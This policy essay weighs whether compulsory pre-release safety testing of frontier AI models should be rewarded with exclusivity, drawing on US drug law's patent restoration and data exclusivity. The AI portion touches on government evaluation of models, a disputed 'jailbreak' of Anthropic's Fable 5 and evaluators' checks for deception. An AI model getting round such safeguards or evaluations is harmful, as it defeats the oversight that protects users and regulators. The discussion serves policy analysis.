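# Should mandatory safety testing of AI before release come with compensating exclusivity?

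## Testing before release and the idea of paying for it with exclusivity

Compensating exclusivity is a period of protection from competitors that a government grants a company to make up for time or money spent on required testing. United States drug law has included this since 1984. A company must run trials of a new medicine and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and the law makes up for part of the lost selling time by delaying cheap copies. AI developers have no comparable federal duty to test, though the leading ones already let outside experts examine their strongest models before release, and several members of Congress want to make this compulsory. If it becomes law, developers may well ask for exclusivity in return.

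Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, on 1 March. The law requires it to hold the model back for 90 days of pre-deployment safety testing, in which evaluators look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The company has already paid for the chips and electricity, but it earns nothing from the model until the end of May, while its competitors go on training theirs. If one of them releases a better model in June, the company will have led the market for a few weeks, when it might have led for more than three months without the delay. The loss is smaller if the same rule also delays the competitors' models. A legislator who thought the loss unfair, or feared that it would lead companies to skimp on the tests, might offer in return a period in which no rival may sell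 a copy of the model, though it is unclear what would count as a copy.

The 90 days come from an earlier draft of this year's executive order on AI. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the draft had a review period of that length, and President Trump dropped it because he thought it would stifle innovation.

### Patents, exclusivity and rents

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the application in the United States. A company with a valid patent on a drug still needs permission from the FDA to sell it, under a separate body of law. Scholars call rules like the FDA's approval regulation, in which a product may go on sale only after required tests and with a regulator's consent.

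The FDA can also keep competitors out even when a drug has no patent. During a period of regulatory exclusivity, the agency will not approve a competing copy. One form, data exclusivity, bars rivals from relying on the first company's test data, so a rival that does not want to wait has to pay for its own trials. The FDA otherwise approves generic copies on proof that they are equivalent to the original, without a repeat of the full trials. The price usually falls steeply once several generics are on sale, so a few extra months without them can be worth a great deal to the company, at the expense of patients and insurers.

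In economics, rent is profit beyond what was needed to get a company to make an investment or run a test. If a company would have run a trial for a reward of $50 million but receives exclusivity worth $300 million, the other $250 million is rent. Buyers pay it through higher prices and get no additional testing. Exclusivity tends to create rent because a legislature usually sets one period for many products, while the value of a month depends on how well each product sells.

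### How the 1984 bargain came about

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. Congress changed this in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove in controlled trials that a new drug worked, and to wait for the FDA to approve it.

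Such trials take years, and they used up part of the drug's patent term. A patent then lasted 17 years from the day it was granted, and companies applied before the trials for fear that someone else would patent the drug first. A company that got its patent in 1965 and its approval in 1975 had seven years left to sell the drug under patent.

The same rules helped the company once its patent expired. A generic firm copying a drug approved after 1962 generally had to prove safety and efficacy again, and few copies could earn back the cost. In 1984 a federal appeals court also ruled that a generic firm infringed the patent even by testing its copy for FDA purposes before the patent expired. The original drug could therefore go without generic competition for years after expiry.

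The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act after Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Henry Waxman, gave generic firms a shorter route to approval and let them test their drugs before the patents expired. It also gave companies that develop new drugs periods of regulatory exclusivity and patent term restoration, which adds time to a patent to replace part of the time used up by testing and official review.

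Companies had already been legally required to run trials for 22 years when Congress granted the extra time, which offset a side effect of that duty rather than inducing companies to run the trials. The same companies got the extra time through a political settlement, in return for accepting much faster competition from generics. An AI version would probably have to introduce the duty and the reward together, without a generic industry as the other party to the bargain.

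### Federal policy on AI testing

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model before release or wait for permission. The government came closest to drug-style approval with a television remark in May, when officials were still coming to terms with how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could hack. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models might have to go through a process that proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

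The order Trump signed on June 2 was milder. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to help decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) point out that the order otherwise kept much of the structure of the 90-day draft. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, not help with biological weapons or a model's readiness to deceive its users.

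Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This wording does not limit any powers the government may have under other laws, although officials have since described the clause as a bar on such requirements.

The difference mattered within ten days, when on the evening of June 12 the government used export control powers to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reason, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak",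 a way round the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and repair its flaws. Anthropic had spent the preceding weeks testing those safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private evaluators, for thousands of hours in total. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and the models came back on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic is an interested party, but nobody in government has published a fuller account.

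In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 but made clear that it would have preferred a different approach. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI evaluation group, then tested the model further, and OpenAI announced a general launch for July 9. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported a "green light", a White House official objected that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decided the timing of their releases.

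Fable was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was limited to selected customers for 13, so both delays were far shorter than 90 days. Present rules also make such delays hard to compensate. Drug law can restore lost time because official dates mark when testing and review began and ended. According to the White House, the company chose GPT-5.6's launch date itself, so on that account there was no compulsory delay to measure or compensate.

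Since then the rules have become more elaborate but no more public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the White House met the large developers on August 4 and settled on a voluntary review framework, which it kept private, displeasing smaller labs. Democrats in Congress were still asking for the text in October, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Officials of the Commerce Department's center have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News.

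### The White House accord

On September 29, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories accept that lawmakers or regulators might eventually have good reason to make the steps binding (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). Until that happens, a company that broke its promise by skipping an audit could still legally release its model.

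In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks what such a pact would change even if every company kept it. He models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research into stronger models. Each lab gains from arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his calibration, the labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Requiring only that every lab put a quarter of its computing power into safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the common rule. The 75 percent is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrations,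 but the reasoning about incentives depends on them less. If an audit leaves the reward for speed in place, each lab has a reason to keep the audit short.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a stronger bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. Mandatory testing does have limited bipartisan support, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, endorsed it in a newspaper article the same day.

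Compulsory access is weaker than approval. Under another bill, which Warner had proposed in July, the government could examine a covered model before release but could not hold it back or make the developer fix problems the tests found. The law firm King & Spalding describes the result as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". A draft from Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would go further. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported its terms on September 11, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized them. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators have not published the text and disagree about who should run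 the tests.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is not part of those talks. Her six-point framework, covered in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for frontier models. Government and private testers would examine the models continuously, before and after release. Her framework too lacks legislative text, and it does not yet settle how the rules would be enforced. It may become more influential in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems, according to a Reuters report carried in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), although Reuters identified no specific bill.

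The states have moved faster but require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to "New York RAISE Act", published in November by the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois comes closest to a testing law. Its SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", published in July by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the audits are annual and not tied to a model's launch, they need not delay any release. None of the three laws requires a developer to wait for a regulator's approval.

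### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

In *Check Before Launch*, Mike Sexton (2026) of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, argues for mandatory vetting of AI models before release. He says that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that companies can leave a voluntary review at any time. Cars are a poor example, since American carmakers certify their own compliance. His stronger argument is that the government already has a veto over releases and uses it without rules. It acted against Fable after another company tipped off officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has similar abilities, stayed on sale. Sexton wants a mandatory review that is as transparent as practicable, run either by CAISI, whose budget he would raise from $15 million to at least $100 million, or by licensed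 private auditors. He concedes that the FDA can take years to reach a decision while AI models ship every few months, and that auditors paid by the labs could approve models without real scrutiny. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expect an agency with that power to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, or of the president. Because AI models produce speech, they particularly fear retaliation against politically disfavoured developers. They think FDA-style approval is unsuited to a technology that changes this quickly. Yet they consider the present arrangement, "a licensing system in disguise", in some ways worse than formal licensing, which would at least come with published reasons and a right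 of appeal. They too want a statute, confined to significant risks and with clear limits on the regulator.

Both camps therefore want Congress to replace improvisation with law, but they disagree about whether anyone can define in advance what makes a model safe enough. The Fable episode supports the sceptics. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that a standard allowing a recall over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. Drug regulators can check whether a medicine beat a placebo in a controlled trial. Until AI evaluators have a comparably clear test, mandatory vetting could repeat the events of June, this time under a statute.

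### Where exclusivity stands in the debate

No known bill or framework in this debate offers developers exclusivity in return for testing. The idea is an analogy with drug law. Hassett borrowed that law's requirement of proof before sale but not the extra period of exclusivity that goes with it. Executive Order 14409 mentions intellectual property only as something to protect from foreign adversaries and while a model is in the government's hands. Sexton proposes no reward either, and one of his conditions is that vetting be light enough not to deter responsible competition, whereas exclusivity works by keeping competitors out.

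Congressional drafts offer developers relief from state AI laws. The Senate draft would override those laws. A House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state rules on AI development for three years and "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A single set of national rules would save every developer some compliance costs, but it would not restore any of the time lost by the company that held its model from March to the end of May.

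## How drug law gives back patent time lost to testing

A company that has just won approval for a new medicine must apply to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to get back lost patent time, under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Extension of patent term*. Morten (2026) reports in *The Second Patent Bargain* that the office had granted 1,077 extensions by December 2025, more than nine in ten of them for drugs. Morten, a law professor at New York University, cites an estimate that Gilead made $10 billion in extra profit from one extension, which protected Genvoya and related HIV drugs from 2022 to 2025. He is not a neutral observer, since he had unsuccessfully petitioned the USPTO, on behalf of an advocacy group, to refuse that extension.

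### Who qualifies, and for which patent

The law also covers medical devices, food additives and colour additives, and Congress added animal drugs in 1988. Morten points out that makers of pesticides and commercial aircraft also lose patent time while they satisfy a regulator but get no extension. Restoration is therefore a concession to a few industries, not a general principle of American patent law. AI developers who wanted it could not argue that every other regulated industry already has it.

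To qualify for an extension, a patent must cover the product, a way of using it or a way of making it. It must still be in force, and the USPTO must not have extended it before. The approval must also be the first for the drug's active ingredient, so a company that spends five years testing a new use for an already approved medicine gets no extension. The patent owner must apply within 60 days of approval.

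A new drug usually has several patents, and the company may extend only one of them. It can pick the patent on the active ingredient, which is hard for a generic firm to overturn, or a secondary patent on a formulation, use or variant, which often expires later but is easier to defeat. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, found that companies put 73 percent of their extensions on active-ingredient patents, although these made up only 28 percent of all patents on the same drugs. The right is also narrower during the extra years, when a patent on the drug itself blocks rivals only for the uses the FDA has approved.

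### The formula

The calculation starts from two phases. The testing phase begins when the company may first give the drug to people and ends when it applies for permission to sell. The review phase runs from that application to approval. Laboratory and animal work before the first human trial does not count, and neither does any time before the USPTO issued the patent. The extension then follows in four steps:

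1. From each phase, subtract any time in which the company did not pursue approval with due diligence.
2. Add half of the remaining testing phase to all of the remaining review phase.
3. If the result is more than five years, reduce it to five.
4. If the patent would then run for more than 14 years after approval, shorten the extension so that it runs for exactly 14.

If the patent has *L* years left at approval, the extension is the smallest of three numbers: the review phase plus half the testing phase, five years, and 14 − *L*. A patent with 14 or more years left gets no extension. The FDA's *Small Business Assistance* page gives the example of a drug that would qualify for the full five years but gets four because its patent has ten years left.

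The law restores all of the review time, which depends largely on the FDA. It restores only half of the testing time, which depends more on the company, so the company still has a reason to finish its trials quickly. The caps came out of a political debate in 1984, when generic firms and others argued that patents were already too long, as Hemphill and Sampat recount.

In practice, the deduction for lack of diligence has little effect, and time spent in slow trials counts toward the extension at the same rate as time spent in fast ones. The U.S. Code defines diligence as the "attention, continuous directed effort, and timeliness" that one can reasonably expect of an applicant. Anyone may petition the FDA to find that a company fell short, within 180 days after the agency publishes its dates, but few people have. A 2017 count that Morten cites found four petitions in the history of the programme,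 of which the FDA had decided one. Even when the deduction applies, it comes before the halving, so a company that wasted a year of trials loses only six months of extension. It loses nothing if one of the caps would have removed those months anyway.

### Two drugs compared

Suppose two companies each hold a patent that lasts 20 years from the application. Both begin human trials in year 2, after the patent has issued, and both work diligently. The first drug needs six years of trials and the second needs ten. The FDA then takes one year to review each drug.

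| | Six years of testing | Ten years of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Year 9 | Year 13 |
| Patent left at approval | 11 years | 7 years |
| Half of testing plus all of review | 3 + 1 = 4 years | 5 + 1 = 6 years |
| Extension after the caps | 3 years (14-year cap) | 5 years (five-year cap) |
| Total protection after approval | 14 years | 12 years |

Four more years of testing thus cost the second company two years of protection. Without restoration they would have cost it four.

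With the same starting date and review time, any testing phase between three and eight years leads to 14 years of protection, because a longer extension makes up for the later approval. The extension stops growing once testing passes eight years, so each additional year of trials shortens the company's protection by a full year. The second drug lost two years of protection because its testing continued through a ninth and tenth year.

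Most companies are in a worse position, since trials tend to begin well after year 2. In averages Morten collects from earlier research, trials start 5.6 years after the first patent application, testing takes 6 years and review takes 1.5. A drug with these timings would have a little under 7 years of patent left at approval. If its patent issued before the trials began, the formula would add about 4.5 years, for a total of just over 11. Because that total is below the 14-year cap, an extra year of testing would shorten the drug's protection by about half a year.

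### Where the dates come from

The USPTO decides whether a patent is eligible and calculates the extension, while the FDA determines how long testing and review lasted and publishes the result. In a Federal Register (2023) notice, the FDA found that Korsuva, a treatment for itching in dialysis patients, had spent 4,381 days in testing and 244 in review. The company had put the start of testing at January 16, 2009, but the FDA used a date three weeks earlier. If the patent had issued before the trials began, the formula would yield an extension of 6.7 years, which the cap would reduce to five. In a Federal Register (2024) notice, the FDA reported 727 days of testing and 244 of review for Voquezna Triple Pak, which treats a stomach infection. On the same assumption, that drug would qualify for an extension of about 20 months.

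The diabetes drug Ozempic received a shorter extension than the simple calculation would give. According to Morten, its testing phase lasted 2,970 days. Half of that is 1,485 days, before any credit for review, but the USPTO granted 1,040. One or more of the statute's limits must have reduced the extension.

The procedure for restoring patent time takes about three years on average. It relies on a rule that companies must notify the FDA before first testing a drug on people, so the agency can check the starting date in its own files. Frontier AI developers file no comparable notice when they begin testing a model. To restore time lost to AI testing, a legislature would first have to define when testing starts, and perhaps what counts as testing, since developers evaluate a model many times while building it.

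### How much time companies recover

Hemphill and Sampat examined 826 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2020, all with at least one patent in the Orange Book, the agency's public list of drug patents. The online appendix to *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* explains that they left out biologics, medicines made from living cells, because different rules govern competition from copies. Companies obtained a patent extension for 571 of the drugs, or 69 percent. The mean extension was 1,076 days and the median 1,022, both a little under three years.

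The limit on the length of an extension reduced 30 percent of all extensions. This share overstates the effect of the five-year cap because it includes 86 drugs that were already in trials when the act passed in 1984, for which Congress had set a two-year cap. The five-year cap affected only 83 drugs, about 17 percent of extensions once those older drugs are excluded. The 14-year cap reduced another 26 percent of all extensions. No cap reduced the remaining 44 percent, but companies still got back only half of their testing time in those cases.

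Hemphill and Sampat compared trial length with the patent time left after approval for 382 drugs that had an extended patent and whose first generic won approval between 2000 and 2023. Before extension, the time left falls steeply as trials get longer. Extension adds time across all trial lengths, and more for longer trials, but drugs with longer trials still tend to have less time left.

Longer trials leave less time on the extended patent after approval, which follows almost automatically from the formula and its caps. The time from approval to the first generic also falls as trials get longer, which is more informative because companies might have made up the difference with other patents. However, the sample contains only drugs that already face generics, so it omits any drug whose maker has so far kept them out. Feldman (2023) studied 236 top-selling drugs and found that 91 percent of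 those with an extension kept their monopoly well past its end, mostly through secondary patents.

Hemphill and Sampat find the slope troubling because companies consider expected protection when they choose which drugs to develop. They suggest that Congress could restore all the time lost in trials or start the patent term at approval. To make this acceptable to generic firms, Congress could allow only one patent per drug. They are less sure how long protection should last, and say nobody knew the right length in 1984 or knows it today.

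### Protection that starts at approval

New drugs also get regulatory exclusivity. For five years after the FDA approves a new chemical entity, meaning a drug with no previously approved active ingredient, generic firms may not submit an application that relies on the original trials. They may apply after four years if they challenge a patent. If the original company then sues in time, the FDA must withhold approval until seven and a half years after it approved the original drug, unless the generic firm wins in court sooner. In Hemphill and Sampat's sample, 802 of 826 drugs had this exclusivity. It runs at the same time as the patent, so it matters most when the patent is weak, missing or about to expire. Its length doesn't depend on how long the company spent on testing. Other drugs that need a full application, such as new versions of older medicines, can get three years of exclusivity.

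Lietzan (2016), in *The Myths of Data Exclusivity*, objects to the common description of these periods as a gift from the government. She argues that rivals can still run their own trials, so the law only delays the shortcut of relying on someone else's. Her description of the law is correct, but by her own figures a full application may cost more than a billion dollars and a generic one no more than a few million. Few rivals will want to repeat the trials at that price when they can wait five years.

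Biologics get longer exclusivity than other drugs. Under a law Congress passed in 2010, the FDA must wait 12 years after approving a biologic before it can approve a close copy through the shorter route. The length has been contentious ever since. In 2011 Henry Waxman, who co-wrote the 1984 act, opposed writing the 12 years into a Pacific trade agreement because the Obama administration wanted to cut the period to seven. Patents on biologics also qualify for restoration under the ordinary formula. For a biologic with ten years of testing, as in the second example above, the extended patent and the exclusivity would end in the same year.

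The European Union grants a supplementary protection certificate, a separate right that takes effect when the patent expires. Under Regulation 469/2009, it lasts for the time from the patent application to the first marketing authorization in the EU, minus five years, up to a maximum of five years. The first drug in the example would get four years and end up with 15 years of protection, while the second would get five and end up with 12. The formula uses only two dates and does not distinguish testing from review or deduct time for delay.

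### What the public receives in return

To get an ordinary patent, an inventor has to publish how the invention works. Morten argues that an extension is a new grant, so the public should get new information in return, and that it now gets almost none. Novo Nordisk's extension application for Ozempic listed the company's tests and their dates over several pages but left out the results. Applicants have a formal duty to disclose relevant facts to the USPTO, but the office has apparently never refused an extension for a breach of it.

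Morten wants the FDA to release three sets of documents on the day the USPTO grants an extension. The clinical overview is the company's own critical account of the evidence, and the clinical summary presents the data without commentary. The clinical study reports describe each trial in detail. Morten would publish them with the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan, so that outsiders could check whether the company had changed its measures of success.

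European and Canadian regulators already publish these documents. Researchers have used them to dispute that the flu drug Tamiflu keeps patients out of hospital, and to show that Canada approved the painkiller OxyContin without properly assessing the risk of addiction. In a 2025 review that Morten cites, Aronson and Onakpoya found that study reports often show smaller benefits and greater harms than medical journal articles do.

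Congress came close to requiring the publication of drug test data in 1984. Section 104 of the Hatch-Waxman Act provides for the release of safety and effectiveness data on request, at the latest when a generic could win approval, unless there are "extraordinary circumstances". The FDA has applied that exception to nearly every drug. Morten attributes this mainly to the agency's reluctance to take on more work, so he wants Congress to make publication mandatory and pay for the staff. The same precautions would make sense in a law that offered AI developers exclusivity in return for publishing their test results, because an agency with a vague exception and no extra money might well withhold them.

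Drug companies have long objected that foreign competitors could use such data to win approval abroad. Morten replies that several important regulators, including those of China and India, do not rely on these summaries when they approve generics. The FDA could also make readers promise not to use the documents for that purpose, as Europe and Canada do, and he knows of no company there that has tried to do so. He would let companies black out real trade secrets, such as a new laboratory test or trial design. He worries less about patients' privacy, because the documents mostly describe groups and he would leave out the forms on individual patients.

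Publication might also hurt sales if it showed that a drug was harmful or useless. Morten considers this a benefit and quotes the Supreme Court's view that such a loss reflects what the product is worth to consumers, not the taking of a trade secret. Companies could ask the FDA to delay publication at least until generics arrive, as section 104 does. Morten sees no need for a delay, because when the USPTO grants the extension, the extended patent and usually the FDA's exclusivity still protect the drug.

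The legal objection is that the Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. In 2010 the FDA backed away from a plan to release more trial data after the industry's main lobby group made this argument. Morten relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, in which the Supreme Court held that a company has no such claim if it hands over data in exchange for a valuable permit and the government has not promised secrecy. He thinks the same reasoning answers the objection that the government would be attaching an unconstitutional condition to a benefit. A patent extension is valuable, and companies can choose whether to apply for one.

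Because the extension is voluntary, a company could decline it and keep its data secret. Morten presents this as a fair choice, but the companies with the most damaging results would have the strongest reason to decline. Few would give up an extension worth billions, but a company whose drug sells poorly, or which expects to lose its patent in court anyway, might prefer secrecy. The USPTO also takes about three years to grant an extension, and doctors would be prescribing the drug without the documents during that time.

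## How testing delays change what drug companies choose to develop

In 2011 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two trials of prostate cancer treatments. In the first, which took three years, researchers gave a drug to men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and found that the drug added 3.9 months of life. The second took 18 years. It enrolled men whose cancer was still confined to the prostate, most of whom could expect to live for years, and researchers followed them for a median of 9.1 years. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, paid for the three-year trial, while the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the 18-year one.

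*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses this pair to illustrate a wider pattern. Drug companies apply for patents before their trials, partly because the trials might disclose enough to make a later patent invalid. A slow trial therefore uses up more of the patent's term.

If a company applies for a 20-year patent on the day its trial begins, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protection, ignoring FDA review time. An 18-year trial leaves two years, or seven with the maximum five-year patent term restoration. A company deciding which project to fund therefore has a good reason to pick the shorter one, even if the longer one would do patients more good.

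### Impatient companies and fixed patents

Budish, Roin and Williams built a model to separate two reasons why a company might avoid slow projects. The company has already invented something and must decide whether to pay for the trials. Its commercialization lag, the time between the invention and its first sale, is *T* years. The trials succeed with probability *p*. Each year of delay multiplies the value of later benefits by *δ*, a number below one that reflects both ordinary discounting and the risk that something better comes along. An impatient company applies a further factor, *η*, for example because its managers care too much about the near future. With a 20-year patent, the company's expected time as a monopolist, in present-value terms, is

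*p* × [(*ηδ*)^*T* + (*ηδ*)^(*T*+1) + … + (*ηδ*)^19].

Society benefits for as long as the product is useful, with or without a patent, and it does not apply the extra factor. Its expected benefit period is

*p* × [*δ*^*T* + *δ*^(*T*+1) + …], with no end date.

The company goes ahead if its monopoly time multiplied by its yearly profit covers the cost of the trials. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the share of the product's useful life that counts in the company's decision. The table shows this share for the two lags in the prostate example, with *δ* at 0.95 and, for an impatient company, *η* also at 0.95. These values are illustrative.

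| | 3-year lag | 18-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Patient company, 20-year patent | 58% | 10% |
| Impatient company, permanent protection | 44% | 20% |
| Impatient company, 20-year patent | 36% | 4% |

A patient company with permanent protection would count 100 percent in both columns. Other things being equal, it would still prefer the quicker project, but society would too, by the same margin. The same holds for a patient company whose protection lasts a fixed number of years from the first sale. It counts less than the full useful life, but the share doesn't depend on the lag. Slow testing therefore distorts the choice between projects only if companies are too impatient or their protection starts before they can sell.

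The model leaves out patent restoration, which would reduce the contrast in the first and last rows. It also assumes that generics take all of the original company's profit as soon as they enter the market, which is roughly right for pills but would be wrong for many other products.

### Cancer trials from 1973 to 2011

Nobody can observe the commercialization lag of a drug that no company developed, so Budish and colleagues studied cancer, where patients' survival time predicts how long a company would have to wait. A company must usually show that its cancer drug lengthens life, and a trial takes longer to show a difference if patients survive for a long time without the drug.

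They counted the trials open to each group of patients in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 and took survival rates from a separate patient registry, which gave them data on 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. About 10 percent of patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, survived for five years, and 11,923 trials were open to them. For regional cancers, which have spread only nearby, survival was about 50 percent and there were 10,404 trials. For localized cancers, survival was about 70 percent and there were 6,083 trials. There were 17,679 trials for recurrent cancers, which have come back after treatment and have a poor outlook. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

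Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost, and in comparisons between stages of the same cancer. It also appeared among FDA-approved drugs.

These counts alone do not show that companies neglect slow projects. Early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or patients with early cancers might be less willing to put up with side effects. A public-spirited investor who was willing to wait would also favour quick projects, so some of the gap could be sensible.

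The economists tested the scientific explanation by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas. The FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints for these blood cancers, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Doctors can tell from blood counts and bone marrow whether a leukaemia has gone into remission, long before they know how many patients will survive. Surrogate endpoints were the basis for 92 percent of approvals for blood cancer drugs, compared with 53 percent for other cancers.

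At a given survival rate, blood cancers had on average about 112 percent more trials than other cancers, and blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials. Where patients die quickly, a surrogate endpoint saves little time, and the two kinds of cancer had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials at every survival rate. This is good evidence that shorter tests attract research, but it comes from a small number of blood cancers, and some other advantage that grows with survival could produce the same pattern.

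Comparing private with public trials gives more direct evidence on whether companies are too reluctant. Where survival was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. Roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor ran for more than 20 years, longer than a patent lasts, and all had public funding except six whose dates appear to contain typing errors. However, about half of the trials in the registry list no sponsor. Public funders may also move into areas that companies have left, in which case the gap between the two percentages is partly a response to the problem and doesn't measure its size.

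The history of cancer prevention drugs fits the same account. By 2011 the FDA had approved six products to prevent cancer. Public money paid for the decisive trials of two, including tamoxifen for women at high risk of breast cancer. The other four relied on surrogate endpoints. Makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, could show that their vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting decades for tumours. No company had brought a cancer prevention drug to market by paying for long trials itself.

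### The 890,000 life-years

Budish, Roin and Williams also estimated how many years of life patients lost because of the long waits. Between 1973 and 2003, five-year survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, and the difference was largest where survival started out high. If survival in the other cancers had followed the same pattern, they estimate it would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average in 2003. In their data, going from certain death within five years to certain survival adds 8.1 years of life, so the gap comes to 1.07 years per patient. Across all Americans diagnosed with these cancers in 2003, that is about 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each.

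The 95 percent confidence interval is $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. Survival statistics can improve just because doctors find tumours earlier, so the economists also looked at death rates and found a similar pattern.

The 890,000 figure compares long waits with short ones, and they warn that it does not measure the harm done by inadequate patent protection or impatient companies. Shorter waits would help patients even if every company were perfectly patient and every patent permanent.

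The study also cannot separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatience. A surrogate endpoint lets a company start selling sooner, which appeals equally to a company that fears losing its patent and to one that dislikes waiting. In both cases, the number of private trials would fall faster than the number of public ones as testing delays grow. This is the main gap in the evidence for choosing a remedy, because longer protection does little for a company that barely values profits 20 years away.

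### What an extra year of protection buys

Lietzan and Acri's *Distorted Drug Patents* (2020) confirms Hemphill and Sampat's finding that drugs that take longer to reach approval end up with less patent life, even after restoration. According to a summary by Shaffer, published by the research centre that helped fund the work, the patents on the 642 drugs in the study had an average of 8.71 years left at approval and gained 2.87. But a sample of approved drugs can't show which projects companies turned down because of the shortfall.

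Better evidence comes from cases in which protection changed but testing requirements did not. In *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, Gaessler and Wagner (2022) studied drugs that lost a patent during development, leaving their makers with only data exclusivity. Because weaker drugs might also have weaker patents, they used instrumental variables to isolate patent losses unrelated to a drug's quality. They found that shorter expected exclusivity made a company less likely to bring the drug to market. The effect came mostly from patents lost early in development and from large companies. Losing a patent doesn't slow a trial, so impatience alone cannot explain the result.

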